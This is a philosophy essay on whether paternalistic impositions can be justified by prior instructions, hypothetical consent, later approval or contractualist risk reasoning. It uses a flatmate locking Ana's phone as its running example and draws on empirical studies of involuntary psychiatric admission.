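1. Something such as drink, panic or craving has clouded the person's judgement when she refuses. It isn't enough that she has changed her mind.
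2. She foresaw this refusal and said what to do about it.
3. The instruction covers a limited time and a limited range of things.
4. She has a way out that works once her judgement clears.

Eric's instruction meets all four, since he can have his keys back in the morning. Smith's lifetime ban fails at least the first and the last. Jessica's instruction meets the first three but fails the fourth, because there is no way out halfway down a canyon. Sun's argument is in any case a reason to stop when someone's body is at stake, unless stopping would lead to serious harm. Husak agrees at least that a man who panics just before cosmetic surgery may withdraw, even though fear has probably impaired his judgement.

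Ana's January instruction gives her no way out before December. Suppose she had instead asked for three months, exempted anything to do with health or money, and required him to hand over the password if she still wanted it two days after asking. He may then make her wait if she demands it late one night, in tears over a film she can't follow, but he has to give it to her if she asks again two days later. The same would apply to a program whose restrictive mode she had switched on herself.

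### What she would have agreed to

In the original story, Ana gave no such instruction. The flatmate can still say that Ana would have agreed to the lock if she had known what the language would bring her. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends some appeals of this kind, but he begins with two objections that seem to rule out all of them.

The standard objection to hypothetical consent, which goes back to Ronald Dworkin's criticism of Rawls, is that it is not consent. To consent is to use a power, and an unused power has no effect. The other objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. If an unconscious woman would have agreed to a blood transfusion, she would have had reasons, such as wanting to live and caring about her family. Those reasons seem to justify the transfusion whether or not we add that she would have agreed.

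To answer the second objection, Enoch compares hypothetical consent with solubility. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have led to the same biological result, the substance's solubility explains that result better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason, then what matters is that she would have agreed. Enoch concedes that this reply may not work for claims that a person would have agreed if she had been rational, because these may just be claims about what reasons she has.

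His answer to the standard objection depends on why actual consent matters, which he examines through five patients who will die without a transfusion.

| Patient | State | Objection to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | Unconscious | None | Permissible |
| Anxious patient | Unconscious | Would refuse from fear of needles | Permissible |
| Anxious patient | Conscious | Refuses from fear of needles | Unsure |
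| Christian Scientist | Unconscious | Would refuse on religious grounds | Unsure, but worse than for the unconscious anxious patient |
| Christian Scientist | Conscious | Refuses on religious grounds | Unsure, but worse than for the conscious anxious patient |

Both the unconscious anxious patient and the unconscious Christian Scientist would have refused, so what they would have said can't explain why their cases differ. Enoch explains the difference by how deeply each refusal reflects the person's commitments. The Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment and wants it to guide her, whereas the anxious patient would probably be glad to lose his fear. Treating her against her commitment is an attack on her self, even while she is unconscious. For Enoch, hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out desires she feels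 alienated from. He calls this concern nonalienation.

Enoch also considers an unconscious Christian Scientist who is sincere but weak-willed, and who would have begged for blood if he had woken up. This patient seems to fall somewhere between the others, which suggests that what he would have said matters as well as his commitments. Enoch admits that he finds the case unclear.

Actual consent also protects what he calls sovereignty. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, so she isn't alienating him from anything. But it is his dinner, and if he insists, the decision is his. What he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant, because respecting his sovereignty means respecting the decision he actually makes.

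Now suppose that Portuguese serves a commitment Ana holds. Her father's family lives in Porto, she has wanted since childhood to talk to them without an interpreter, and she sees her reluctance to study as a weakness she would be glad to lose. Without this reluctance, she would have agreed to the lock. On Enoch's account, the lock is then less of an attack on her, much as a transfusion is less of an attack on the man who fears needles. But she was awake and said no, and hypothetical consent can't change that. It would be different if her flatmate couldn't ask her. If she were on a long flight and the last place on a Portuguese course were about to go, he could reasonably sign her up, since she could cancel when she landed.

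In the original story, learning Portuguese serves none of Ana's commitments, so the flatmate has to appeal to how happy the language would make her. A man being warned about a damaged bridge, by contrast, already wants not to fall. Ana might still be moved by the prospect of decades of happiness, as most people would be. But that is a guess based on people in general, of the kind Shiffrin distrusts, and it adds little to the claim that the benefit outweighs the burden.

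Ana's refusal doesn't come from a deep commitment either. She would rather spend her evenings on other things, so her complaint resembles the one about the salt, except that the lock lasts a year and affects much more than a dinner. How serious her complaint is depends partly on whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because having the final say usually helps people live by their deep commitments, a question Enoch leaves open. If sovereignty matters only because it helps in this way, the Ana with family in Porto has almost no complaint about the lock. It seems more plausible that she has a fairly strong one, which is some reason to think that sovereignty matters in itself.

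### Does consent do the work?

Husak suspects that consent contributes nothing to the justification of paternalism. He starts with Billy, a four-year-old who will eat only ice cream. Billy's father withholds it until he finishes his vegetables. Billy objects loudly, but nobody thinks his objection matters. Husak cites five factors to explain why the father is justified: the interference is small, health is obviously valuable, the method is likely to work, Billy is badly placed to decide, and a father is the right person to step in. On Husak's view, paternalism is justified when it is reasonable, and these factors help to show when it is.

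He then compares adults who gave an earlier instruction with adults who didn't. Patricia is as drunk as Eric, but she has merely mislaid her keys, and Jill has found them. Husak can't see why Jill should return Patricia's keys but keep Eric's. He also thinks that Odysseus's crew would have been right to leave him tied up even if he had never told them to, because nobody should obey a madman who is leading them to their deaths.

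But in both examples other people are in danger. A drunk driver may kill someone else, and the crew are on the ship that Odysseus would wreck. Jill and the crew therefore have reasons to refuse that aren't paternalistic. A cleaner comparison would be between two women equally keen to learn Portuguese and equally likely to give up, only one of whom has asked for a phone lock with a two-day wait. The flatmate may make her wait the two days, but he shouldn't lock the other woman's phone.

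Husak admits that his view seems counterintuitive even to him. He suggests that an earlier instruction may seem important because it is evidence that the person needs help, but the two women need help equally. He also suggests that the instruction might make someone the right person to interfere by creating a special relationship like the one a father has with his son. He isn't sure whether such a relationship is necessary. If it is, then consent does matter, because it can determine who may interfere, which is much of what defenders of consent wanted.

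His doubt is most convincing in emergencies, when someone can't think clearly and is about to come to serious harm. Agreement matters more when a competent adult is in no danger and the interference would only add a good to her life. Husak's own factors don't favour the flatmate either. The lock was a heavy burden, Ana was able to decide for herself, and being flatmates is not much of a special relationship.

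## Whether her approval afterwards counts

The flatmate locked Ana's phone without her agreement, but he may have expected her to agree later. Many people who impose something on someone else say, "You'll thank me one day." If agreement given after the event counts, then perhaps he had the permission he needed, even though it came twenty years later.

### A parent's wager

Gerald Dworkin suggested something like this in 1972, in a few lines about parents. He calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise, and speaks of "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome.

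Dworkin presented this as a moral limit on parents' power. A father who expects that his daughter will never see the point of a rule has a reason to drop it, but it doesn't follow that he may do anything she will later welcome. In Dworkin's view, parents may restrict children in the first place because children can't yet make fully rational decisions and can come to lasting harm.

For adults, Dworkin relies on what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses, instead of on later approval. He returns to hindsight only briefly, in the case of a driver who thinks fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. After a serious accident, Dworkin says, this driver would admit that it wasn't so much trouble after all. The driver's later opinion is evidence that he misjudged the inconvenience, but it doesn't show that he gave permission.

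In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) built a full theory on actual consent, including later consent, and claimed that her condition was both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer 1979) describes the core of this condition as requiring that the person either consent explicitly beforehand or, afterwards, consent explicitly or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter needs the clause about dispositions because people rarely ask. But it brings her close to hypothetical consent. If Ana dies at thirty, and only decades of speaking Portuguese would have changed her mind, Carter has to guess what an older Ana would have said.

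Van De Veer objected that a person who can give up a right still has it until she does. Even if Ana gives up her complaint at forty-five, her flatmate was violating her right throughout the locked year, and it is hard to see how she could change that now. He also thought it strange for the morality of an act to depend on whether the person lives long enough to consent to it.

Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic of appeals to later consent, argued that an owner can't turn a theft into a loan by coming to approve of it, as Gunderson reports in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008). Gunderson adds that rights would protect people poorly if others could override them and then wait to see whether those people consented. By 2009, most philosophers regarded the idea of justifying an act by later consent as dead.

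### Not minding

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tried to revive the idea that later consent can make an earlier act permissible. He wants a better justification than paternalism for practices such as medical research on emergency patients, who can't be asked in time. He argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, the objections can't show that later consent never does.

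He first argues that nostalgia doesn't discredit later approval. Adults forget how miserable they were at school, so they approve of it too easily. But people also agree to things in advance without thinking about the unpleasant parts, and nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. Both cases show only that consent should be informed.

Chwang answers the charge that later consent makes no sense by denying that such consent is a kind of gratitude. People can consent to things they don't want, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant instead of her own. They can also be glad of things they don't consent to. In a case he takes from Van De Veer, thugs knock you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes and kills everyone on board. You are very glad you missed it, but you can still think the thugs acted wrongly and demand compensation. Similarly, if a prankster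 throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside, you can be pleased when you find out and still ask him to pay for the bag.

Chwang holds that consent at any time involves not minding, in the practical sense of giving up one's right to complain or demand compensation. For example, a graduate student had recently cited an unpublished draft of his and asked permission afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted him to cite it, but he didn't mind and told him so.

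This distinction is helpful even if one rejects the rest of his argument. At fifty-five, Ana might say that she loves speaking Portuguese, that she is glad her flatmate locked her phone, or that she no longer holds it against him. She gives up her complaint only if she says the last of these. If her flatmate concludes from either of the others that she has forgiven him, he makes the same mistake as the thugs.

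It is less clear that giving up a complaint makes the original act permissible. Once Chwang told the student he didn't mind, the student owed him nothing, but the student had still taken a chance by not asking first. Chwang says a later event can give someone a power now, as when a person can get a loan today because he will repay it. But the borrower gets the money because the bank has agreed to lend it, and he would get it even if he were going to default. Ana had not agreed to anything, and her later consent is more like cancelling a debt, which frees the debtor without showing that he never owed anything.

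### Death and changes of mind

Suppose someone does something to a woman because he reasonably expects her to consent later, but lightning kills her before she can. Chwang distinguishes two ways of judging acts. If we judge them by the facts, this act is unjustified because she never consented. But then a surgeon also acts without justification if he operates because someone has tricked him into believing that his patient agreed. If we judge acts by reasonable expectations, both acts are justified. Critics who see a difference between the two cases are judging prior consent by expectations and later consent by facts.

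This answers the objection about death, but Chwang accepts that if expectations are what matter, then strictly speaking the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent and not from the consent itself. The flatmate's defence then depends on a prediction he made just after Ana had told him no. Nobody can check a consent that doesn't exist yet, whereas a surgeon who has doubts about a consent form can ask the patient.

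Chwang replies that some later consent is easy to predict, such as that of Mill's man at the unsafe bridge. But the example doesn't show that later consent is what justifies stopping him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that stopping the man would be justified even if he condemned it afterwards, as long as nobody knew in advance that he would. His condemnation would only make it wrong to stop him again.

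Kasachkoff asked what happens if the person is grateful at first and later regrets it, and how many times she may change her mind. Chwang points out that people also waver before an act. We can't always rely on the last answer before it, because the person may have been sober yesterday and be drunk now. And if someone insists on the last moment before the act, a defender of later consent can equally propose the first moment after it.

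The two cases are less alike than he suggests. A person can waver beforehand only until the act takes place, and whoever acts can go by her latest answer, but she can waver afterwards for the rest of her life. If Ana accepts the lock at thirty, resents it at fifty and accepts it again at seventy, anyone who holds that her consent makes it permissible has to choose one of these answers or accept that the flatmate's guilt comes and goes. This difficulty doesn't arise if later consent only cancels what he owes her. Once she has calmly told him to forget it, she can't reopen the matter at fifty unless he deceived her, just as she couldn't demand repayment of a debt she had forgiven.

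### Approval that the imposition produced

In Chwang's next case, a mad scientist does things to passers-by and brainwashes them into consenting afterwards. Their consent obviously doesn't count, but neither does prior consent obtained by brainwashing. Chwang thinks both kinds of consent fail because they bypass the person's own reasoning. If the victim had an earlier opinion, we can also say that opinion counts for more than the one the scientist gave her.

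Chwang admits that children are a harder case. A child who grows up in a strict sect may later approve of every restriction because her parents taught her the values by which she judges them. She had no earlier opinion for them to override. But ordinary parents shape their children's later approval in the same way. Chwang says that some ways of producing approval are legitimate and others aren't, and leaves it to consent theorists to work out which.

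The parallel with prior consent is weakest here. To manufacture someone's consent in advance, one has to do something extra to her first, such as brainwashing her or lying to her. An imposition can produce later approval all by itself, without any trick. A boy whose parents send him to a military school against his will may come out believing that boys need military schools. He may have reasoned his way to this view from what he saw there, so a rule against bypassing people's reasoning would not exclude it. And an imposition that changes someone more deeply is, if anything, more likely to win her approval, which is a strange reason to think better of it. (The same worry will apply to an AI assistant whose refusals shape what its users come to think about being refused.)

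We can't ignore all approval that depends on the imposition, though, or nobody's approval of her own education would count. A woman who learned to read at school can value being able to check a contract, and people who never went to school would agree that this is worth having, so her approval has support from outside her schooling. The atheist son has much less outside support when he approves of his year at the seminary for making him devout, because he is relying on beliefs he acquired there.

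### Refusals at the time

Among the gravest cases, which Chwang leaves until last, is a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, justifiably believing that they will change their attitude afterwards. Chwang first suggests that readers may be picturing women who are glad afterwards, and that if the women simply didn't mind, Don Juan was "arguably" permitted to go ahead. The second claim is very hard to believe, because he knew the women were refusing when he went ahead.

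Chwang then grants that it is rape and offers another explanation. Agreeing to sex in advance doesn't override a refusal at the time either, so he concludes that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal can outweigh consent given at another time. By contrast, someone who has agreed in writing to sell his Beatles records tomorrow has less freedom to change his mind.

He is right about the parallel, but it weakens his own position more than he notices. In Dougherty's cases of the pierced ear and the lawn, which have nothing to do with sex, a present refusal also overrides prior consent. If later consent is only as strong as prior consent, a refusal at the time will usually override it too, and Ana was refusing all year.

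Prior consent can sometimes override a later refusal, as Eric's did when he told Jill to keep his car keys, but only because he gave the instruction in advance. Consent given afterwards can't serve as an instruction, so it seems most useful where nobody refused, as with the student's citation and some emergency research, or where the person who refused couldn't think clearly.

### Being glad either way

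Even if Ana's approval didn't give her flatmate permission, he might take it as evidence that he chose well for her. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives a reason for caution. Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should, which looks like good reasoning.

She then imagines parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with friendships and strengths that he owes partly to his deafness. They will love him as he is, and both he and they will be glad of the decision. By the same reasoning as before, they should refuse the implant. But if they choose the implant, they can expect to love the hearing Stevie and be glad of that decision. They can't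 be required both to choose the implant and to refuse it, so the reasoning must go wrong in at least one case.

Harman sets aside cases where later gladness is confused or misinformed, such as a drug that makes its user happy with terrible choices. The parents' gladness has neither flaw. She asks whether the reasoning depends on a more general principle, that someone should now prefer what she reasonably expects she will later reasonably prefer, provided she also reasonably expects to be in no worse position then to know or evaluate the matter. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, because a future self with better evidence is a kind of expert. The principle is less plausible for preferences. Stevie's parents will prefer the life they know partly because they love the particular person he has become, and they don't have that reason before they choose.

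Ana's friendships raise the same problem. Without the lock, she might have spent her free evenings singing in a choir, made her closest friends there, and been just as glad at fifty-five that nobody had made her learn Portuguese. If so, her actual gladness is reasonable but does little to justify what the flatmate did. The man at the bridge is also glad that someone intervened, but his case is different because he might not have lived to be glad of anything if nobody had stopped him.

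Later gladness is therefore better evidence when the person would have regretted the alternative. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses a related objection to relying on what parents say about parenthood, which is that they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. Anyone who wants to learn from Ana's approval should ask her about the locked year itself, as well as about the people she met because of it.

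### How often approval comes

Some psychiatrists have defended involuntary admission by arguing that patients would be grateful later. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory, and psychiatrists have roughly tested it.

For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission, and 62 percent of them again a few weeks after they left. Of the 64 patients who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52 percent) later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed to be there later said they hadn't.

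The difference is striking, but some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily. Among those admitted involuntarily, 61 percent still said they hadn't needed it. Patients also did not come to feel less coerced or more fairly treated. Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even when they now thought they had needed treatment.

Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues conducted a much larger study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*. They recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries and later asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). If scores above 5 count as approval, 55 percent of the 1,809 patients reached at one month approved, as did 63 percent of the 1,613 reached at three months. Approval at three months ranged from 46 to 86 percent across countries,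 and differences in patients' diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances did not explain this variation.

The researchers had lost 713 patients by three months. If all of them disapproved, the true approval rate for the original group would be about 44 percent, and if all approved, about 74 percent. The extremes are unlikely, since the patients who stayed in the study resembled the original group in the ways the researchers recorded. But only half of the eligible patients took part, and people who resent a hospital may well avoid its researchers.

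Approval doesn't always grow with time either. Priebe and colleagues also give figures for twenty other English hospitals, where 45 percent of patients approved at one month and 50 percent at three. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a 2022 Norwegian study, cites English research in which only 40 percent thought their admission justified after a year. The researchers didn't reach the same patients each time, so we can't tell how many changed their minds.

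The Norwegian researchers also found that nearly a third of involuntary patients wanted to be in hospital when asked after admission. If these patients approve later, they haven't changed their minds. Suppose that 30 percent of the patients in the European study had wanted admission all along and still approved at three months. The other 70 percent would then account for the remaining 33 points of approval, which means only about 47 percent of those who hadn't wanted admission later approved of it. The 30 percent comes from another country, but the calculation shows how easily the overall approval rate can overstate the number of people who changed their minds.

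How staff treated the patients may also matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that among 1,353 patients in ten European countries, 57.7 percent of those whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6 percent of the others. Katsakou and colleagues interviewed patients about their reasons. Some thought coercion had been necessary because they couldn't recognise at the time that they needed help. Others had mixed views: they believed they had needed treatment urgently, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. Asking patients only whether admission was right would miss much of what they think.

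### What the figures can justify

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, suggests that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this doesn't cancel their earlier refusals, but it may show that doctors were right not to give those refusals too much weight. This seems correct when illness has impaired someone's judgement. A doctor who knows that patients in a certain state often come to think they needed help has a better reason to override a refusal than a doctor who is merely confident in his own opinion.

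But he can't know from the figures whether the patient in front of him will approve. Even in the country with the highest approval rate, about one patient in seven didn't approve, and those patients still have whatever complaint they had. The figures also don't support overruling healthy adults like Ana, whose refusals don't come from an acute illness that will pass.

The studies also measure approval, but nobody asked the patients whether they had given up their complaints. In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites research in which 51 percent of committed patients said they had been violated as a person during their care. Some people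 may well believe both that they needed help and that they were wronged by the way they got it.

Dax Cowart held a view of this kind about the treatment that saved his life. In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned Cowart over most of his body. He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. For months he endured excruciating burn treatment while asking his doctors to stop and let him die. A psychiatrist found him competent to decide, but his doctors continued the treatment. He later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy to be alive. He also spent decades arguing that his doctors had been wrong to force treatment on him, and said he wouldn't want anyone to force him through it again even if he knew how well his life would turn out.

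Cowart's case is harder for a defender of later consent than Ana's, because his doctors prevented a very great harm and he valued the life they saved. His position is no more contradictory than hers, though one might suspect that he was inconsistent or that he had found a cause and couldn't let it go. One can still think the doctors did the right thing, perhaps because saving a young man's life matters more than his refusal, but Cowart's happiness doesn't count as his consent.

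### A test for later approval

Anyone who appeals to a person's later approval should be able to show that it meets five conditions:

1. It was predictable. Whoever imposed the burden had good evidence, when he acted, that this particular person would come to approve.
2. It is informed. She remembers or knows what the burden was like, what else he could have done, and how her life might have gone without it.
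3. It is stable. She still approves after some time, when she is calm and no longer depends on the people who imposed the burden.
4. The imposition didn't produce it. She approves for reasons that she could have accepted before, or that people who never went through it can also accept.
5. It amounts to giving up the complaint. She doesn't merely like the result, or even the act, but no longer holds the act against the person who did it.

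Only the first condition concerns what someone knew when he acted. Good reason to expect approval that would meet the other four can help to justify acting for a person who can't be asked or can't think clearly. Suppose a nurse holds down a feverish man who is trying to pull out his drip because he thinks it is a snake. She can be nearly certain that he will recover, hear what happened and not mind. She still acted rightly if he dies of something else that night and never gets the chance to approve.

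A prediction that a competent person will later approve is normally too weak to override her clear refusal. If she does approve and meets the last four conditions, she releases the person who imposed the burden from owing her an apology or compensation, but her approval doesn't make it true that he was allowed to impose it.

Ana's approval of her Portuguese is informed and has lasted for decades. Whether it meets the fourth condition is doubtful, because she values the language mainly for friendships that the lock made possible, though many people who never had a locked phone would also value such friendships. Her approval clearly fails the fifth condition, since she still tells her flatmate that he had no right to lock her phone. She could change that at any time by telling him to forget about it, and he could then stop apologising. But that would not give him permission to lock the next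 flatmate's phone.

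## Whether the burden could be justified to her in advance

When the flatmate locked Ana's phone, he knew roughly what her prospects were, but not how the year would turn out or what she would think of it at fifty-five. Contractualists would ask whether he could have justified the lock to her at the time he locked it. Most recent work on justifying risks this way starts from T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory.

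### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. Alm (2008) uses a simplified version that is easier to apply in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*. In this version, a person's complaint against a principle must concern what the principle does to her. She can reasonably reject it if there is an alternative against which nobody else has an equally strong complaint.

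Complaints don't add up across people. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers should interrupt the broadcast.

The complaints also belong to positions that anyone might occupy, not to particular people. To judge the lock, we have to state the principle behind it, perhaps "anyone may overrule an informed adult about how she spends her time if he expects this to make her life go better". Then we compare the complaints of people who would be overruled with those of people who would miss out if nobody could overrule them. Ana is in both groups, because she has a bad year if people follow the principle and never learns Portuguese if they don't.

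### A hundred locked phones

Contractualists who write about risk mostly discuss policies that affect many people, so suppose a city locks the devices of 100 adults for a year. Each of them loses 10 units as a result, and their chances of learning the language are independent. The city is considering a hard but very useful language, which gives each person a 60 percent chance of gaining 25 units, and an easier but less useful one, which gives each person a 90 percent chance of gaining 17.

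| | Hard language | Easy language |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's prospects | 0.6 × 25 − 10 = +5 | 0.9 × 17 − 10 = +5.3 |
| Likely result | 60 people gain 15, 40 lose 10 | 90 people gain 7, 10 lose 10 |
| A loser's complaint if the city goes ahead | 10 | 10 |
| A gainer's complaint if it doesn't | 15 | 7 |
| Ex ante verdict | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex post verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

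The ex ante version measures complaints by people's prospects. Everyone expects to gain from both programmes, so nobody can reasonably reject either. The ex post version measures complaints by how people end up. It can still be applied in advance, because even with the easy language, the chance that at least one of the 100 will lose is above 99.99 percent. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that such a person's complaint should count in full, "even if we cannot identify the person in advance" (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*).

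Taken together, the ex post verdicts are strange. The city may leave about forty people worse off but not ten, even though the programme with ten losers gives everyone slightly better prospects. This happens because we compare one loser with one gainer. A gainer ends up ahead by the gain minus the burden, so the programme passes whenever the gain is at least twice the burden, however many people lose. If the chance of learning the hard language were only 0.3, everyone would have an expected loss of 2.5, but the programme would still pass because a gainer would end up 15 ahead and a loser only 10 behind.

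An ex post contractualist could avoid this by giving weight to the number of people affected when their complaints are of similar size. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) discusses one such principle, Partial Aggregation, which allows many fairly serious harms to outweigh a more serious one but never allows trivial harms to do so. If 7 is close enough to 10, the ninety people who would gain from the easy language might outweigh the ten who would lose. Francis argues against the most popular versions of both the ex ante and the ex post view, so the dispute is still open.

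Johann Frick gave the main argument for the ex ante version in a 2015 paper, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. If we use the second vaccine, we can expect about a thousand children to die. Death is much worse than a paralysed leg, so the ex post version requires the first vaccine.

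Frick considers just one of the children, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same reasoning holds for every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her, given what we knew. Scanlon used to reason ex post but has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

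Steuwer adds that the ex post version gives too much weight to how many people a single decision covers. In his example, every Californian will lose a little finger because of polluted water, and a chemical that would prevent this carries a one in forty million risk of death for each person. Across the state, someone may well die. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of any death is only about 1 percent. An ex post contractualist may therefore have to let each county release the chemical but forbid the state to release it everywhere, although every resident faces the same risk either way.

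The same problem arises with the phones. If a hundred flatmates each lock one phone to teach the easy language, each is deciding about one person, whose complaint of 10 is discounted to 0.1 × 10 = 1 because she will probably gain. If the city locks all hundred phones, someone almost certainly has a complaint of 10. It is hard to believe that locking her phone wrongs her only because the city also locked ninety-nine others.

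### Someone who is certain to lose

A burden is harder to justify by people's prospects when the facts already determine who will lose. Suppose ten of the hundred have a reading disorder that will stop them from learning the easy language. If the city knows who they are, each of them is certain to lose 10 while everyone else gains 7, so even the ex ante version forbids the programme. The city should at least let those ten keep their own language.

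Now suppose the city has tested everyone but lost the names that go with the results. It knows that exactly ten people will lose, but on the available evidence each person still has a 90 percent chance of gaining. Frick judges the programme by that evidence, so on his version it becomes permissible again.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* uses an example to show how odd this is. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and we must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass or the 25 made of heavy glass. A shot at the ordinary box will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. Shots at the heavy boxes will kill nobody, but the cracked glass will disfigure the people inside, lowering the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see Zeta, contractualists will tell us to save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's prospects are about 9.62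 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's version, we should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. But being unable to see Zeta doesn't seem like a good reason to let her die.

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante version without this result. "The person in the ordinary box" refers to one particular person, even if we don't know her name, and she is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, so her complaint should count in full. Steuwer calls such people doomed, and distinguishes them from luckless people, who had a real chance of doing well but lost. The city can truthfully tell a luckless person that she could have done well.

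| Who will fail to learn the easy language | Frick's ex ante version | Steuwer's ex ante version | Ex post version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing settles this yet | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Ten people with the disorder, but nobody knows who they are | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Ten people with the disorder, and the city knows who they are | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

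Steuwer's verdict about the lost test results is easier to accept than Frick's, but it depends on real chances in the world, not only gaps in our knowledge. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* doubts that such chances exist. If it is right, everyone who loses was certain to lose from the start, and Steuwer's version will forbid the easy language just as the ex post version does. It would also be very hard to find out whose failure to learn a language was ever a matter of real chance. But a city can look for signs that some people are likely to lose, and excuse them before it appeals to the average.

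Ana may know something about herself that her flatmate doesn't. Perhaps she has tried to learn three languages and forgotten them all, which puts her chance of success at 0.2. Her prospects are then 0.2 × 25 − 10 = −5, whatever usually happens to people like her. Steuwer stresses that contractualists care whether an act is justifiable to someone, not whether anyone has persuaded her. So the flatmate can't appeal to his ignorance of her three failed attempts, especially when he could have asked her why she was refusing.

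After the burden has started, a person may also discover that she will lose. Frick considers researchers who pick people at random for harmful medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone may expect to benefit from the research, but after it the researchers impose severe hardship on particular people. His Decomposition Test rules this out by requiring that each act, not just the policy as a whole, be justifiable to everyone when the researchers perform it.

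The test applies to a year-long lock because the flatmate makes a new decision each time he refuses to give Ana the password. Suppose that after six months she has learned almost nothing and her chance of success has fallen to 0.1. The remaining six months would burden her by 5 more units, so she can now expect 0.1 × 25 − 5 = −2.5 from continuing. Even if her prospects once justified the lock, he should now give her the password.

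### What the losers can claim

Suppose the city goes ahead with the easy language, and ten unlucky people each end up 10 units behind. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain what we owe such people. He uses Rahul Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on his field. Each person under the flight paths had a one in a million risk of such an injury. If $500,000 would make up for a lost arm, the airlines could pay that sum to anyone they injure, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths fifty cents in advance and nothing more. Both schemes are worth the same to each person beforehand. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already had his fifty cents.

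The city faces a similar choice if it has 100 units to spend on compensation and can give either one unit to each of the hundred people or ten units to each of the ten losers. Everyone's prospects improve by one unit either way, so the ex ante version gives no reason to prefer helping the losers. A defender might say that people fear large losses and would want insurance. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for an ordinary dislike of risk. The defender might instead appeal to a general duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer replies that a duty limited to emergency aid would still leave Jeb much worse off than he needs to be. A duty generous enough to make up for his injury would make flying permissible on the ex post version too, so that version would no longer be the much stricter view its critics complain about.

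Kumar, who defends the ex ante version, thinks a principle that permits flying should require due care and give injured people a claim to compensation. This seems right, though it is hard to explain that claim by prospects alone. Compensation also brings the two versions closer together. If each person who fails to learn the easy language receives compensation worth slightly more than 3 units, her remaining loss is less than the 7 that a gainer would forgo, so the programme passes even the ex post test. This assumes that paying the compensation doesn't burden anyone too heavily, and that something can make up for part of a lost year.

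### Who receives the justification

So far, each person has had a single complaint that reflects both her losses and her gains. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, uses a case much like Parfit's Child's Burden to show how much this matters. A disabled child can get treatment only if the family moves to the city. If that child also bears the losses of moving, the parents may move as long as the long-term benefits are larger. If the losses fall on a second child, the parents have to justify the move to someone who will get nothing from it.

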